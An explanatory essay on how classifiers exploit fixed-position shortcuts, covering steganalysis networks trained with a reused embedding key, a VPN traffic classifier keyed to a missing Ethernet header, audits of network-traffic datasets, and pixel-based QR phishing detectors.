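Suppose instead that the class word comes first on 90% of the training passes and last on the other 10%. A rule that reads only the first place fails on many of the others, so their error signal stays high. The network could then memorize those passes by name, learn to read a few more fixed places, or learn to search for the word. Memorizing would fail on new passes with the word at the end. Reading more places would work for familiar layouts, but only searching would work for a layout the network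 had never seen.

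## Where have positional shortcuts inflated published results?

In one case, neural networks appeared to beat the standard method for detecting messages hidden in photographs, because the researchers had hidden every message in much the same pixels. In another, a classifier seemed to recognize VPN traffic almost perfectly, but most of its VPN samples lacked a header that all the other samples had.

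### One key for every photograph

Steganography hides a message in an ordinary-looking file, often by making some pixels of a photograph slightly lighter or darker. Steganalysis is the attempt to detect such messages. Researchers call the original photograph the cover and the altered one the stego image. Unlike an encoded image, a stego image shows visible objects, but some of its pixels carry a message, and a secret key helps determine which ones.

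Pibre, Pasquet and colleagues (2015), in *Deep learning is a good steganalysis tool when embedding key is reused*, trained networks to tell covers from stego images. They cut 10,000 grey photographs from seven cameras into 40,000 squares of 256 by 256 pixels and used the S-UNIWARD algorithm to hide data in a copy of each, at 0.4 bits per pixel, or about 26,000 bits per square.

The standard method at the time calculated 34,671 statistical features of each image and passed them to an ensemble of simple classifiers. It misclassified 24.67% of the test images, compared with 50% for random guessing. A convolutional network misclassified 7.4%, and a fully connected network 8.66%.

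But the team had used the same key for every image. Their software was a simulator, which alters pixels as the real algorithm would but doesn't store a message. It gives each pixel a probability of change and uses random numbers to decide which pixels to alter, and reusing the key repeats those numbers.

Suppose the simulator gives each pixel a random number between 0 and 1 and changes the pixel if that number is below its probability of change. A pixel with the number 0.01 then changes in every photograph where its probability is above 1%, while a pixel with the number 0.95 hardly ever changes. With a single key, each pixel position gets the same number in all 40,000 squares. Pibre and colleagues counted the changes at each position and found that some pixels never changed and others almost always did.

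A network that learns these places has a much easier task. Suppose that hiding a message makes 900 known pixels one grey level lighter, and that each pixel naturally differs from its surroundings by about three levels. The change is hard to detect in a single pixel because the natural variation is larger. But if that variation is independent between pixels, the average over all 900 has a random error of only 3/√900 = 0.1 levels, and the one-level shift is ten times that. A fully connected network can compute this average with a single unit. If the key changes with every image, there is no fixed set of pixels to average.

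The table gives the error rates with one key and with a new key for each image.

| Test | Standard method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network | Larger convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key, same cameras | 24.67% | 8.66% | 7.4% | Not reported |
| One key, other cameras | 48.29% | 5.89% | 5.16% | Not reported |
| New key per image, same cameras | Not reported | Not reported | 45.31% | 38.10% |
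| New key per image, other cameras | Not reported | Not reported | 42.07% | 48.99% |

With new keys, the convolutional network scored 45.31%, little better than guessing. The team appears to have retrained it on images with varying keys, because they say it could not find any pattern and then improve the result by adding filters. If so, the 45.31% measures how well this design could learn without the fixed pattern, not how the original network failed when the pattern moved.

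Pibre and colleagues chose their design by comparing more than 40 networks on images that shared a key, so their search favoured designs that preserve location. Removing pooling, the step that shrinks the maps of responses, improved the results by more than 8%. The winning network kept 258,064 separate responses for each image and passed them to fully connected layers, which held nearly all of its 259 million weights. A design chosen using images with varying keys might have done better than 45.31%.

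The paper gives seven reasons for the network's success. Six concern its architecture and training, and the last is the reused key. The error rates with new keys suggest that the reused key mattered most, although the architecture helped the network exploit it.

### Why a test on other cameras didn't help

Steganalysis is usually harder on photographs from a new camera, because their statistics may differ from those of the photographs used to train the detector. Pibre and colleagues therefore tested their networks on 1,008 photographs from six cameras that were not in the training data. The standard method did barely better than guessing, but the convolutional network's error fell to 5.16%. The team attributed the drop to the new photographs having less texture.

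The new photographs were the same size as the old ones and the team used the same key, so the hidden changes fell on much the same pixels as before. The test varied the pictures but kept the one regularity the network relied on. A rule that checks fixed pixels is also less sensitive to what a photograph shows than a rule based on the statistics of the whole image, so the shortcut made the network look unusually robust.

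The results with new keys support this explanation. Without the fixed pattern, the larger network was no longer robust to a change of camera, and its error rose from 38.10% on the familiar cameras to 48.99% on the others. The smaller network was too close to guessing in both tests for its results to be very informative.

Pibre and colleagues suggested two explanations for the robustness. The networks may have specialized in the fixed pattern of changes, or the two convolutional layers may have produced features that didn't depend on the camera. To support the second explanation, they cited an experiment in which they gave the output of a smaller network's convolutional layers to the standard ensemble classifier, which did slightly better than the complete network. But this output was 57,600 numbers per image, so it probably still recorded where each response came from, and the ensemble could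 have used the fixed pattern too.

### The same mistake in another laboratory

Couchot, Guyeux and colleagues (2016) made the same mistake with a different network in *Steganalysis via a Convolutional Neural Network using Large Convolution Filters*. Their photographs were 512 pixels wide, and the network's second layer had 64 filters of 509 by 509 pixels. Each filter fitted into only four positions, so it worked almost like a template for the whole image. The team had reasoned that large filters would suit messages scattered across a picture, but such filters are also well suited to learning a fixed map of altered pixels.

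This team also trained its network on 4,000 images from one database and tested it on 8,000 from another, each with and without a hidden message. Again, the key was the same for both databases. At 0.4 bits per pixel, the network classified 95.44% of images correctly for one hiding algorithm and 97.09% for another.

Changing the payload didn't expose the problem either. A network trained on messages of 0.1 bits per pixel recognized 99.56% of the stego images that carried 0.4 bits per pixel. One would expect this if a larger payload raises the probabilities of change, because pixels with low random numbers would still change, along with others. The same network correctly identified only 59.39% of the covers, so part of its success with stego images came from a tendency to label images as stego.

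A reviewer for *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* spotted the reused key. Couchot and colleagues then issued a corrected version with an erratum note and added "with Same Stego Key" to the title. Both teams had used C++ programs from the same laboratory at Binghamton University. Pibre and colleagues suspected that another team's earlier, less successful network had also learned from images with a single key.

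Later in the year, *Improving Blind Steganalysis in Spatial Domain* (2016) called the reused key a mistake in both teams' work. It reported that with different keys, detection was far worse than with the standard method. The paper also proposed a criterion for choosing between a convolutional network and the standard method, and cited work showing that convolutional networks remained competitive, so the mistake had discredited particular results but not the whole approach.

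The reused key also became a stated condition of the published results. On *LIRMM_Net*, a web page about their paper, Pibre, Pasquet and colleagues suggest that a reader whose network isn't performing well first check whether they are using the same key and the simulator.

When a sender reuses a key, the network's rule is a legitimate attack, because the reuse makes the message easier to detect. Pibre and colleagues cite earlier researchers who used the same weakness to locate hidden messages. The broader claim that the networks had surpassed the standard method at finding hidden messages in general was inflated.

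### A missing header in VPN traffic

The second case uses a public collection of network recordings called ISCX VPN-nonVPN. A published classifier took the first 784 bytes of each session, an exchange of data between two computers, and arranged them as a 28-by-28-pixel image. A one-dimensional convolutional network then labelled the session as VPN or non-VPN.

Its reported scores were close to perfect. For non-VPN traffic, precision (the share of samples assigned to a class that belong to it) was 100%, and recall (the share of a class's samples that the classifier finds) was 99.9%. For VPN traffic, precision was 99.9% and recall was 100%.

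Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, reproduced the classifier and its results. They then used their program Trustee to build a small decision tree that imitated the classifier. The tree used three of the 784 bytes and matched the classifier's output on every test sample.

The layout of a recording explains why three bytes were enough. The first 24 bytes describe the file and the next 16 give the time and length of the first packet, so the packet itself starts at byte 40, counting from 0. In all non-VPN samples, the packet began with a 14-byte Ethernet header, which contains the hardware addresses of the receiving and sending devices. About 90% of the VPN samples had no such header, so the rest of the packet started 14 bytes earlier. The table compares the two layouts for a packet using IPv4, the older version of the internet protocol.

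| Byte | No Ethernet header (most VPN samples) | Ethernet header (all non-VPN samples) |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 101, the code for a recording without this header | 1, the code for an Ethernet recording |
| 40 | IP version and header length, usually 69 | First byte of the receiver's hardware address |
| 43 | Second byte of the packet length | Fourth byte of the receiver's hardware address |
| 47 | Part of the fragment offset | Second byte of the sender's hardware address |
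| 49 | Transport protocol, 6 for TCP or 17 for UDP | Fourth byte of the sender's hardware address |
| 54 | Third byte of the sender's IP address | IP version and header length, usually 69 |

The tree first checks whether byte 49 is at most 17. In a VPN sample without an Ethernet header, byte 49 is always 17 or less, because all the VPN traffic used TCP or UDP. In a non-VPN sample, byte 49 is part of the hardware address of one of the machines the researchers used to make the recordings. Only two of those machines had a value of 17 or less (13 and 2).

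The other two bytes handle the exceptions. If byte 49 is low, the tree checks byte 43 to pick out the few non-VPN samples. If byte 49 is high, it checks byte 47 to pick out the few VPN samples. A VPN sample without an Ethernet header can't have a high byte 49, so every sample that reaches the byte 47 check must have the header. The tree is therefore comparing hardware addresses in both classes, although Jacobs and colleagues describe byte 47 as having a different meaning in each.

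This is a layout mismatch. Neither the protocol number nor the hardware address indicates whether a session went through a VPN. If somebody recorded new VPN traffic with Ethernet headers, byte 49 would hold part of a hardware address in those sessions too. If that byte's values were spread evenly from 0 to 255, the tree's first step would put only 18 in 256 of those sessions, about 7%, on the VPN side.

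### What happened when the bytes changed

Jacobs and colleagues checked whether the network used the three bytes in the tree. In the VPN samples, they replaced bytes 43, 47 and 49 with values typical of non-VPN samples, which would make the tree misclassify every VPN sample. The team then altered whole ranges of bytes. The table gives averages over the two classes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

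| Bytes altered | Average precision | Average recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.889 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.831 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.753 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

The baseline of 0.955 is lower than the published scores, perhaps because the validation data were different. Changing the three bytes made no difference to the network. So although the tree had matched the network's decisions perfectly, the network was not using the tree's rule, or at least not that rule alone.

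This is possible because the missing header shifts the whole packet, so dozens of bytes differ between the classes and the network need not rely on only three. Suppose 50 bytes each add one point to the score for the correct class. Reversing three of them, so that each subtracts a point instead, lowers the total from 50 to 44, and the label stays the same. A tree stops adding bytes as soon as it can separate the samples, so it shows one sufficient shortcut and omits other bytes that would also work.

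Some backup shortcuts lie outside the packet. Byte 23 directly encodes the type of recording, and the team left it intact when they altered bytes 32 to 63. The time of recording, which starts at byte 24, may have been another shortcut. In the two samples that Jacobs and colleagues print, the times are about 15 days apart. Two samples can't establish that the classes came from different periods, but if the classes did, the network could also use the date to tell them apart.

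After the team altered the first 128 bytes, average recall was close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. F1 was even lower, which suggests that the network put most samples in one class. The remaining 656 bytes contributed little to its decisions. Much of that data was probably encrypted, and well-encrypted data should look random.

The last row of the table doesn't measure how much of the original score came from shortcuts, because the first 128 bytes also contain some legitimate information, such as packet lengths. The altered samples were also unlike anything in the training data, which can lower accuracy by itself. A cleaner comparison would be to give every recording the same headers and retrain the network.

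### Backups that appear after retraining

A neural network can also find new cues when researchers remove the old ones before training. Jacobs and colleagues showed this with nPrint, a format that gives every bit of the standard packet headers a fixed position and writes −1 if a bit is absent, so a missing header can't shift the rest. A model trained on this format to recognize network attacks had an F1 score of 0.999.

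The format had prevented a layout mismatch, but the data contained other shortcuts. Each packet has a counter that limits how many network devices can forward it, and different operating systems start it at different values. The people who made the recordings had launched most attacks from one computer running Linux and one type of attack from a computer running Windows. Two bits of the counter were enough to separate the Windows attacks from everything else. Jacobs and colleagues removed the most useful fields one after another, retraining the model each time. When only the bits for optional TCP settings remained, the model's F1 score was still 0.990.

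*Beyond Measurement Metrics* used the ISCX recordings to compare masking fields only at test time with masking them during training as well. The task was to recognize applications such as Skype or Netflix. The input started at the IP header, so a missing Ethernet header could no longer shift the bytes. A convolutional network trained without IP addresses was 93.62% accurate. When the researchers also masked the port numbers and two TCP counters at test time, accuracy dropped to 50.21%. With those fields masked in both training and testing, accuracy was 91.12%.

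The masked fields were highly informative. On average, 87% of an application's combinations of two port numbers and a protocol were unique to it. Another model, given only the port numbers and one TCP counter, reached 93.28% accuracy. These fields were sufficient for high accuracy but not necessary for it. The retrained network must have used other information, and its score doesn't show whether that information was meaningful or another artifact of the recordings.

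In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with three transformer-like networks that read packets. They replaced the IP addresses with zeros, either in the test data only or in both the training and test data. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores across all classes.

| Network | Task | Original addresses | Zeros in the test data only | Zeros in both |
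|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaTC | Malware and ordinary traffic | 99.4% | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| NetMamba | Malware and ordinary traffic | 99.4% | 86.4% | 99.4% |
| ET-BERT | Encrypted web traffic | 82.4% | 4.3% | 35.3% |

The first two networks' scores fell almost entirely because the input was unfamiliar, since retraining restored them. ET-BERT recovered only part of its score after retraining. It may have needed the addresses, or the zeros may have been a poor match for its pretraining data.

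A network that scores highly after retraining may still do poorly on data from computers it wasn't trained on. Yu and colleagues also split the data so that sessions started by the same computer never appeared in both the training and test sets. On the ISCX recordings, this lowered YaTC's macro-F1 from 78.3% to 23.2% and NetMamba's from 72.6% to 23.6%. Much of what these networks had learned was specific to the computers in the training data.

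### The audits of 2026

*Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents BiasSeeker, a method for finding suspicious fields before anyone trains a classifier. BiasSeeker splits each packet into named fields and measures how much each field reveals about the label. Wang, Xie and colleagues applied it to 19 public datasets of VPN traffic, malware and encrypted applications.

The measure is adjusted mutual information. For a field X and a label Y, it is

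AMI = (I − E) / (max{H(X), H(Y)} − E),

where I is the information that the field and the label share, E is the amount they would share by chance, and H(X) and H(Y) measure how varied each of them is. The subtraction matters for fields with many values. If a field had a different value in every packet, it would identify every label in the dataset without helping with new packets. Its I would equal E, and its score would be zero.

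IP addresses and port numbers ranked near the top in all three tasks. An expert then has to decide which of the high-ranking fields are shortcuts, because a legitimate field should also predict the label. Wang and colleagues sort the suspects into three groups:

- Identifiers, such as IP addresses, port numbers and the name of the server.
- Counters and timestamps whose starting values depend on the computer or the session.
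- Technical fields that reflect the network more than the application, such as checksums and the TCP window size, which states how much data a computer is ready to receive.

To test the last group, they compared the same applications on a fast, stable connection and on a slow one that lost packets. They measured the change in each field by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 2.36 for window size but only 0.05 for IP packet length, so a classifier that relies on window size might fail on a different connection.

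Wang and colleagues also removed or randomized fields in six of the datasets. On the ISCX recordings, randomizing addresses and ports lowered NetMamba's accuracy from 88.5% to 78.2% and a decision tree's from 91.3% to 83.4%. Hiding addresses and ports lowered accuracy in all six datasets. Removing server names sometimes raised accuracy slightly in their figures, although they report that it also lowered accuracy in all six. They split each dataset at random into training and test data, so their results measure how much a classifier relies on a field, not how well it would do on another network.

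*ShortcutCatcher* (Zhao, Boffa and colleagues, June 2026) describes a program that trains a classifier and lists its five most important fields. The program removes each field separately, retrains the classifier and tests it on a small verification set from a later time or a simulated new network. It then discards the field whose removal gives the best result and repeats the process. The final score comes from a third set that plays no part in these choices.

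One task was to recognize six kinds of service, such as chat or video streaming, within VPN traffic. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a macro-F1 of 88.0% on test data drawn at random from the same period as the training data. It scored 11.0% on later recordings, and 43.7% after ShortcutCatcher had removed fields. These figures are rough because the later set contained only 240 sessions, but the gap between 88.0% and 11.0% is far too large to come from sampling error.

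For a harder test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the IP addresses and shifted the timestamps in the later data to imitate a different network. The training-set scores are lower here because the team also split the training data by time.

| Dataset | Classes | Test data from the training set | Simulated new network | Simulated new network after removing fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services within VPN traffic | 6 | 53.9% | 11.4% | 36.4% |
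| Mobile apps, recorded a month apart | 27 | 66.5% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| Mobile apps, different versions | 25 | 70.5% | 16.6% | 28.5% |
| Encrypted websites | 120 | 61.4% | 9.5% | 20.5% |

Removing fields improved scores on all four datasets, but they remained well below the original ones. Zhao and colleagues regard the lower figures as a realistic estimate of how hard the tasks are. The improvement depended on the classifier. On the VPN data, a small neural network scored 21.2% before the removal and 21.1% after.

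The new network was partly artificial, which makes the test somewhat circular. The researchers changed addresses and timestamps because they already suspected them, and ShortcutCatcher then identified those fields as shortcuts. It also found a shortcut they hadn't expected. In the app recordings, all the packets in a session had the same TCP checksum, a number that should depend on each packet's contents. The recording computers left this calculation to their network hardware, so the software captured the packets before the correct checksum was in place. The repeated number identified the session, and because the original researchers had recorded one app after another, ranges of these numbers also corresponded to particular apps.

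Both audits examine fields one at a time, so they can miss shortcuts that require two fields together. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A field can be part of a shortcut even if it shares no information with the label on its own, although Wang and colleagues argue that it must share some. For example, a module from the class word in a masked QR code could score zero on BiasSeeker's measure and still reveal the label when combined with the format bits.

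Both audits use software that parses each packet into named fields. The protocol number goes into the protocol column whether or not an Ethernet header comes before it, so the original VPN classifier's rule based on byte 49 can't arise in such a table. The audits can reveal that a classifier depends on the wrong field, such as an address or a timestamp. To find a layout mismatch, researchers have to examine the bytes in the positions where the classifier receives them.

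## What do phishing detectors that read raw QR pixels learn?

A phishing QR code leads to a website that imitates a bank, an employer or another trusted organization to steal passwords or money. The usual defence is to decode the code and examine the web address. Several teams have instead trained classifiers to judge a code from its black and white squares alone. The classifiers score well above chance, but the teams tested them mostly on codes made from the same collections of addresses as the training codes. The classifiers may therefore have learned how those collections differ rather than what makes an address dangerous.

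Trad and Chehab (2025), in *Detecting Quishing Attacks with Machine Learning Techniques Through QR Code Analysis*, give two reasons for not decoding QR codes. Decoding may expose people or security software to an attack that no one has identified yet. QR codes can also hold Wi-Fi passwords, payment requests and other data that tools for checking web addresses don't cover.

The safety argument is weaker than it sounds, because decoding a QR code only produces text. The danger begins when somebody opens the address, and software can check the text without opening it. For example, *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (Ismail, Ibrahim and Mahmoud, 2026) describes an address classifier that makes no network calls. If the encoder's settings are fixed, the address alone determines the modules, so they can't contain evidence that the decoded text lacks.

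### Six classifiers and 4,761 pixels

Trad and Chehab took 5,000 phishing and 5,000 legitimate addresses from PhishStorm, a collection of 96,018 addresses available as Aalto University's *phishstorm phishing legitimate url dataset* (2014). They encoded 9,987 of these 10,000 as version 13 QR codes with one pixel per module and no border, so each image was 69 by 69 pixels, or 4,761 in total. They treated each pixel as a feature, trained six conventional classifiers on 80% of the codes and tested them on the rest.

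| Classifier | How it combines the pixels | Accuracy | Share of phishing codes found | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 200 decision trees, each correcting the earlier ones | 82.9% | 80.4% | 0.9106 |
| XGBoost | 150 trees of the same general kind | 82.6% | 80.4% | 0.9083 |
| Random forest | 100 independent trees | 79.9% | 70.7% | 0.8908 |
| Logistic regression | One weighted sum | 79.8% | 76.2% | 0.8737 |
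| Decision tree | Up to three yes-or-no checks per code | 75.8% | 78.6% | 0.8138 |
| Naive Bayes | Treats each pixel as independent evidence | 63.8% | 30.4% | 0.6531 |

AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen phishing code higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The abstract reports the best AUC, 0.9106, for XGBoost, but the results table lists that figure for LightGBM.

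A high AUC can still mean many false alarms. LightGBM's precision implies that it flagged about 15% of the legitimate codes. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark of phishing websites, gives the formula for precision at other mixes of the two classes:

precision = Rr / (Rr + F(1 − r)),

where R is the share of phishing codes found, F is the share of legitimate codes flagged and r is the share of all codes that are phishing. If r were 1%, roughly the level that Ismail and colleagues give for real incoming traffic, only about 5% of LightGBM's alarms would be correct.

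All six classifiers, like a fully connected network, treat the image as a list of separate numbers, so none of them can search for a pattern wherever it occurs. They can only read fixed places, and it is an open question what information those places contain.

The decision tree classified 75.8% of the codes correctly, even though its depth limit of three means it checks at most three pixels on any one code and at most seven across all codes.

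### Why most pixels go unused

Trad and Chehab mapped how much each pixel mattered to the three best classifiers and found that most pixels contributed almost nothing. They then retrained all six classifiers on selected pixels. The best AUC rose slightly, to 0.9133, for LightGBM with pixels chosen by the random forest. This was the best of 18 combinations on about 2,000 test codes, so the gain may be due to chance. Naive Bayes improved much more, to as high as 0.8010, probably because fewer useless pixels affected its predictions.

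The team concludes that detection depends on specific regions of the code. One likely reason is that most of each code was padding. Version 13 holds up to 425 characters at level L, far more than a typical address needs. In one training set, described in *PHISHREV+* (2026), phishing addresses averaged 63 characters and legitimate ones 45. With its header and terminator, a 63-character address would fill 66 of the 428 data codewords, leaving 362 for padding.

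At level L, the encoder splits these codewords into four blocks. An address of up to 104 characters fits in the first block. The other three blocks then have only two possible contents before masking, depending on whether the address length is odd or even. Including their error correction, these three blocks make up three quarters of the codewords. Trad and Chehab call their error-correction level "low" but give its tolerance as 15%, the figure for level M. At level M, most of the data codewords would still be padding.

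Because so much of the content was repeated, the encoder probably also chose the same few masks for most codes. The colour at each fixed place would then be fairly consistent across codes, which may explain why logistic regression did so well even though it can't undo the mask.

### Length, openings and the habits of collections

Address length is an obvious candidate for the cue, since the length count and the start of the padding reveal it at fixed places. In the *PHISHREV+* training set, 31.5% of phishing addresses were longer than 63 characters, compared with 20.4% of legitimate ones. For addresses of up to 127 characters, a single bit of the length count shows whether the address is longer than 63. But a rule based on this threshold would be right only about 56% of the time with equal numbers of each class. Length could explain much of Trad and Chehab's result only if it separated the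 PhishStorm classes better than this, or if the classifiers combined it with other cues.

The opening characters of an address could be one such shortcut. "https://" has one more letter than "http://", which changes the fifth character and moves the rest of the address by eight bits. In a collection of about a million addresses, *CIC-Trap4Phish* (Nejati, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) found that malicious ones were more likely to start with "https", by about 0.6 standard deviations. Ismail and colleagues similarly warn that a classifier trained mostly on addresses starting with "www" can mistake plain "google.com" for phishing. Their best address classifier was 99.8% accurate on held-out data, but their system still checks a list of 10,000 popular domains before using an address classifier.

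Such differences can come from how researchers collect addresses. *SOK* (2019), a survey of phishing research, warns that results can be inflated because popular sources of legitimate addresses list only domain names, while phishing sources give complete addresses. *Reliability and Robustness analysis of Machine Learning based Phishing URL Detectors* (2020) gives the example of a list that contained "www.netflix.com" but not "www.netflix.com/au/login". A classifier trained on such data could learn to tell home pages from deeper pages rather than to detect phishing. To reduce the difference, the study collected longer legitimate addresses from 1,500 domains. *Look Before You Leap* (2020) removed "http://", "https://" and "www" to avoid skewed results.

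It isn't clear which of these differences exist in PhishStorm, because Trad and Chehab don't report lengths or openings by class. In *Can Features for Phishing URL Detection Be Trusted Across Diverse Datasets?*, Mia, Derakhshan and Pritom (2024) tested how well a classifier of decoded addresses works on a new collection. They trained XGBoost on 20 features common to two collections, most of them lengths or counts of characters. Its accuracy was 92% and 93% when it was trained and tested on the same collection, but fell to 51% and 59% when it was trained on one and tested on the other.

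Some of this drop may come from differences in how the two collections recorded the features. For example, the share of addresses indexed by Google differed sharply between them. A classifier trained on both collections scored 91% on one and 92% on the other, so the features were still useful when the training data included the collection being tested.

### Features of the whole code

In *QRïS*, Akram, Sood and Hassan (2025) criticized Trad and Chehab's fixed settings and their use of pixels that have no individual meaning. Akram and colleagues generated 400,000 codes from two collections of addresses and let the version and mask vary. Their classifiers used 24 features of each code, such as its version, error-correction level, proportion of black modules and number of colour changes along the rows.

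On the first collection, XGBoost reached 83.18% accuracy and an AUC of 0.912. On the second, a random forest had the best accuracy, at 80.21%. Increasing the first collection from 20,000 to 200,000 codes raised XGBoost's accuracy by less than two percentage points. The team trained and tested on each collection separately, yet took the similar results as evidence that the method generalizes.

Most of these features don't depend on individual modules, so the result isn't a clear case of a classifier reading a fixed place. Address length can still influence them, because longer addresses need larger codes. The version number, the number of alignment patterns and the counts of black and white modules all reflect the code's size. Akram and colleagues suggest that long phishing addresses may explain some of the differences. In their worked example, the phishing code had a higher version than the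 legitimate one.

They also list earlier convolutional networks with higher scores, although Trad and Chehab had called their own pixel-based method the first. Minocha, Goyal and Gandhi reported up to 98.13% accuracy on 10,000 codes. Lourenco and colleagues reported 97.13%, 86.65% and 74.18% for three networks, using 35,300 legitimate and 10,000 phishing addresses. If their test data had the same proportions, a classifier that always answered "legitimate" would have scored 77.9%, better than the weakest network.

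### Decorated codes and a million plain ones

In *ALFA*, Akram, Sood and colleagues (2026) applied the existing *QRïS* classifier to 100 QR codes made with 11 online generators. The codes had logos, colours and unusual module shapes, and the team's software converted each one to a black-and-white grid before classification.

| Codes | Flagged as phishing | Judged legitimate | Not processed |
|---|---|---|---|
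| 50 phishing | 44 | 3 | 3 |
| 50 legitimate | 27 | 22 | 1 |

The classifier missed about 6% of the phishing codes it could process (the paper prints this as "0.06%"), but it wrongly flagged 55% of the legitimate ones. Much of its success with phishing codes therefore came from flagging most codes of either kind.

These figures were measured after a step that repairs misread modules in the finder, alignment and timing patterns and in the white strips around the finder patterns. Without the repair, the classifier flagged 34 legitimate codes instead of 27. The repaired modules carry no part of the address, so at least some of the verdicts depended on the decoration. The experiment didn't test the same addresses in plain codes, so it can't separate the effect of decoration from that of new addresses.

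Nejati and colleagues ran the closest thing to a larger replication of the pixel experiment. They trained a convolutional network on about a million QR images and several language models on the decoded addresses. The images contained the same information, but the network recovered less of it, with an F1 score of 0.8828 compared with 0.9609 to 0.9930 for the language models.

The team describes the two classes of image as almost indistinguishable. The classes' silhouette score, which measures how well groups separate, was 0.002, where zero means the groups overlap. But this score compares whole images, so it can miss a cue in a few modules, and the network evidently found some difference between the classes.

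The detector may have relied on the source of the address. All the legitimate addresses came from two collections, Chakraborty and PhiUSIIL, which also supplied some of the malicious ones. The remaining malicious addresses came from four other sources, so any pattern found only in those four would indicate a malicious address.

### Does the structure signal risk?

Trad and Chehab conclude that a QR code's structure correlates strongly with phishing risk, and that their method can find signs of that risk "regardless of the type of data encoded". Elsewhere they caution that the importance maps "do not imply that QR codes visually encode malicious intent", and they attribute the patterns to statistical differences between the encoded addresses. They also acknowledge that they tested only web addresses.

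There is little reason to expect the method to work on QR codes that don't contain web addresses. A Wi-Fi code, for example, typically starts with "WIFI:" and contains a network name and password, so the places that would hold parts of a web address hold something else. Testing the method on Wi-Fi codes would require labelled harmful and harmless examples, and Trad and Chehab know of no such dataset.

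Classifiers trained on QR codes of web addresses may be reading patterns specific to their dataset from fixed positions in the code, rather than learning what distinguishes phishing. Trad and Chehab's classifiers read fixed positions by design, but neither they nor the later teams tested whether the cues found there indicate phishing in general or are specific to the dataset. Their experiments show only that the modules predict the labels within the same dataset. Mia and colleagues' results across datasets favour the dataset explanation, but they tested features of decoded addresses, not pixels.

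In a direct test, researchers could control the obvious cues by pairing phishing and legitimate addresses of equal length, giving them all the same opening and encoding them with the same version, error-correction level and mask. They would train a pixel classifier on one collection and test it on held-out codes from that collection and on codes from another. They would then repeat the experiment with unmatched addresses.

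If the structure signals risk in general, the AUC should stay well above 0.5 on matched codes from the new collection. If it falls to about 0.5 there but stays high on matched codes from the original collection, the classifier has learned regularities of that collection. If matching alone brings the AUC most of the way down to 0.5, the classifier was relying mainly on length or openings. Those features could still be useful warning signs if they also worked in the new collection before matching.

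A text classifier trained and tested on the same addresses would be a necessary comparison. If it also failed on the new collection, the two collections' addresses might have too little in common, and the pixel classifier's failure would be weak evidence about QR codes.

The data for this test already exist. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Trap4Phish 2025* includes both the QR images and the address strings. Chakraborty and PhiUSIIL each contain phishing and legitimate examples, so researchers could train on one and test on the other after removing any addresses that appear in both.

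## How can one tell whether a classifier depends on position, and whether it matters?

Ordinary software often reads data from fixed positions. Byte 9 of an IPv4 header always gives the transport protocol, so a program is correct to read it there. The program also checks the version and header length in byte 0, so it can detect a different layout. A classifier that has learned a fixed position from examples usually has no such check.

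A fixed format can also make a classifier robust to noise. Leygonie and colleagues report that in all their experiments, the network correctly classified at least every code that the decoder read. Dependence on position becomes a fault in three situations:

- The layout can change in use, for example because another issuer puts the fields in a different order.
- Somebody can exploit the dependence. The sender of a phishing QR code can add a meaningless ending to the address, which moves the start of the padding.
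- The developers describe the result as decoding or understanding. Leygonie and colleagues write that they trained their network to "locate" the class word as well as predict it, but a network that checks one fixed place doesn't locate anything.

Sometimes the task itself requires a model to use position. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) uses three small text tasks in the same format to separate the need for position from the need for content. In the first, the model has to return the digit a given number of places from the end, which requires only position. In the second, it has to return the value paired with a letter that occurs once, which requires only content. In the third, it has to return the later of two values paired with the same letter, which requires both.

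Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) take a stricter view in *Look at the First Sentence*. They argue that a network should learn to read independently of where answers usually appear, because nobody can guarantee that real documents follow the same pattern. This is convincing for ordinary text, but for encoded data, a technical standard sometimes does guarantee the pattern.

### What a real health certificate contains

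The imitation passes had a class word because Leygonie and colleagues based them on what a person sees after scanning a pass, including whether it is valid. The code itself contains different data. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1073* (2021) sets out the format of the EU certificate. The issuer writes the data in a compact binary form, signs it, compresses it, encodes it as Base45 text, and adds the prefix "HC1:". The World Health Organization's *SMART Trust* specification uses the same signed container.

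In a code of the French pass's size, the mode and character count take 15 bits, and alphanumeric mode packs two characters into 11 bits, so the prefix "HC1:" always fills bits 15 to 36. Software can properly read it there to identify the format, and any future version that breaks compatibility must use a new prefix. But every certificate in this format starts with "HC1:", so the prefix doesn't show whether a certificate is valid.

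No plain word for validity follows it. The closest equivalent is the result of a COVID test, which the issuer writes as a number, such as 260415000 for "not detected" or 260373001 for "detected". Compression gives common values shorter codes and replaces repeated text with references to earlier text, so a different name can change both the bits that represent the result and their position.

Validity also depends on information outside the image. A verifier must reject a certificate after its expiry time, so the same QR code can be valid one day and invalid the next. Before processing the contents, the verifier must also check the signature with a public key that isn't in the certificate. A classifier that receives only pixels has neither the date nor the key.

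A classifier could still score well on a badly collected dataset by reading a fixed position. The compressed data begins with two bytes that reflect the compression setting. In Base45, the text after the prefix usually starts with "6BF" at the default setting and "NCF" at the strongest. If the genuine certificates in a dataset all used one setting and the researchers made forgeries with the other, the fifth character would be enough to tell them apart.

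### A linear model on the pixels

The simplest test is to train a logistic regression, which gives each pixel one weight, on the same images, without using the network. This model can't search the image for a pattern, so a high score shows that fixed places are enough to predict the labels in that dataset. On the phishing codes, for example, logistic regression came within about three percentage points of the best classifier.

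This tests the data, so it doesn't show what the network uses. Jacobs and colleagues add that if a few inputs are enough to classify the data, the problem may just be simple and not need machine learning.

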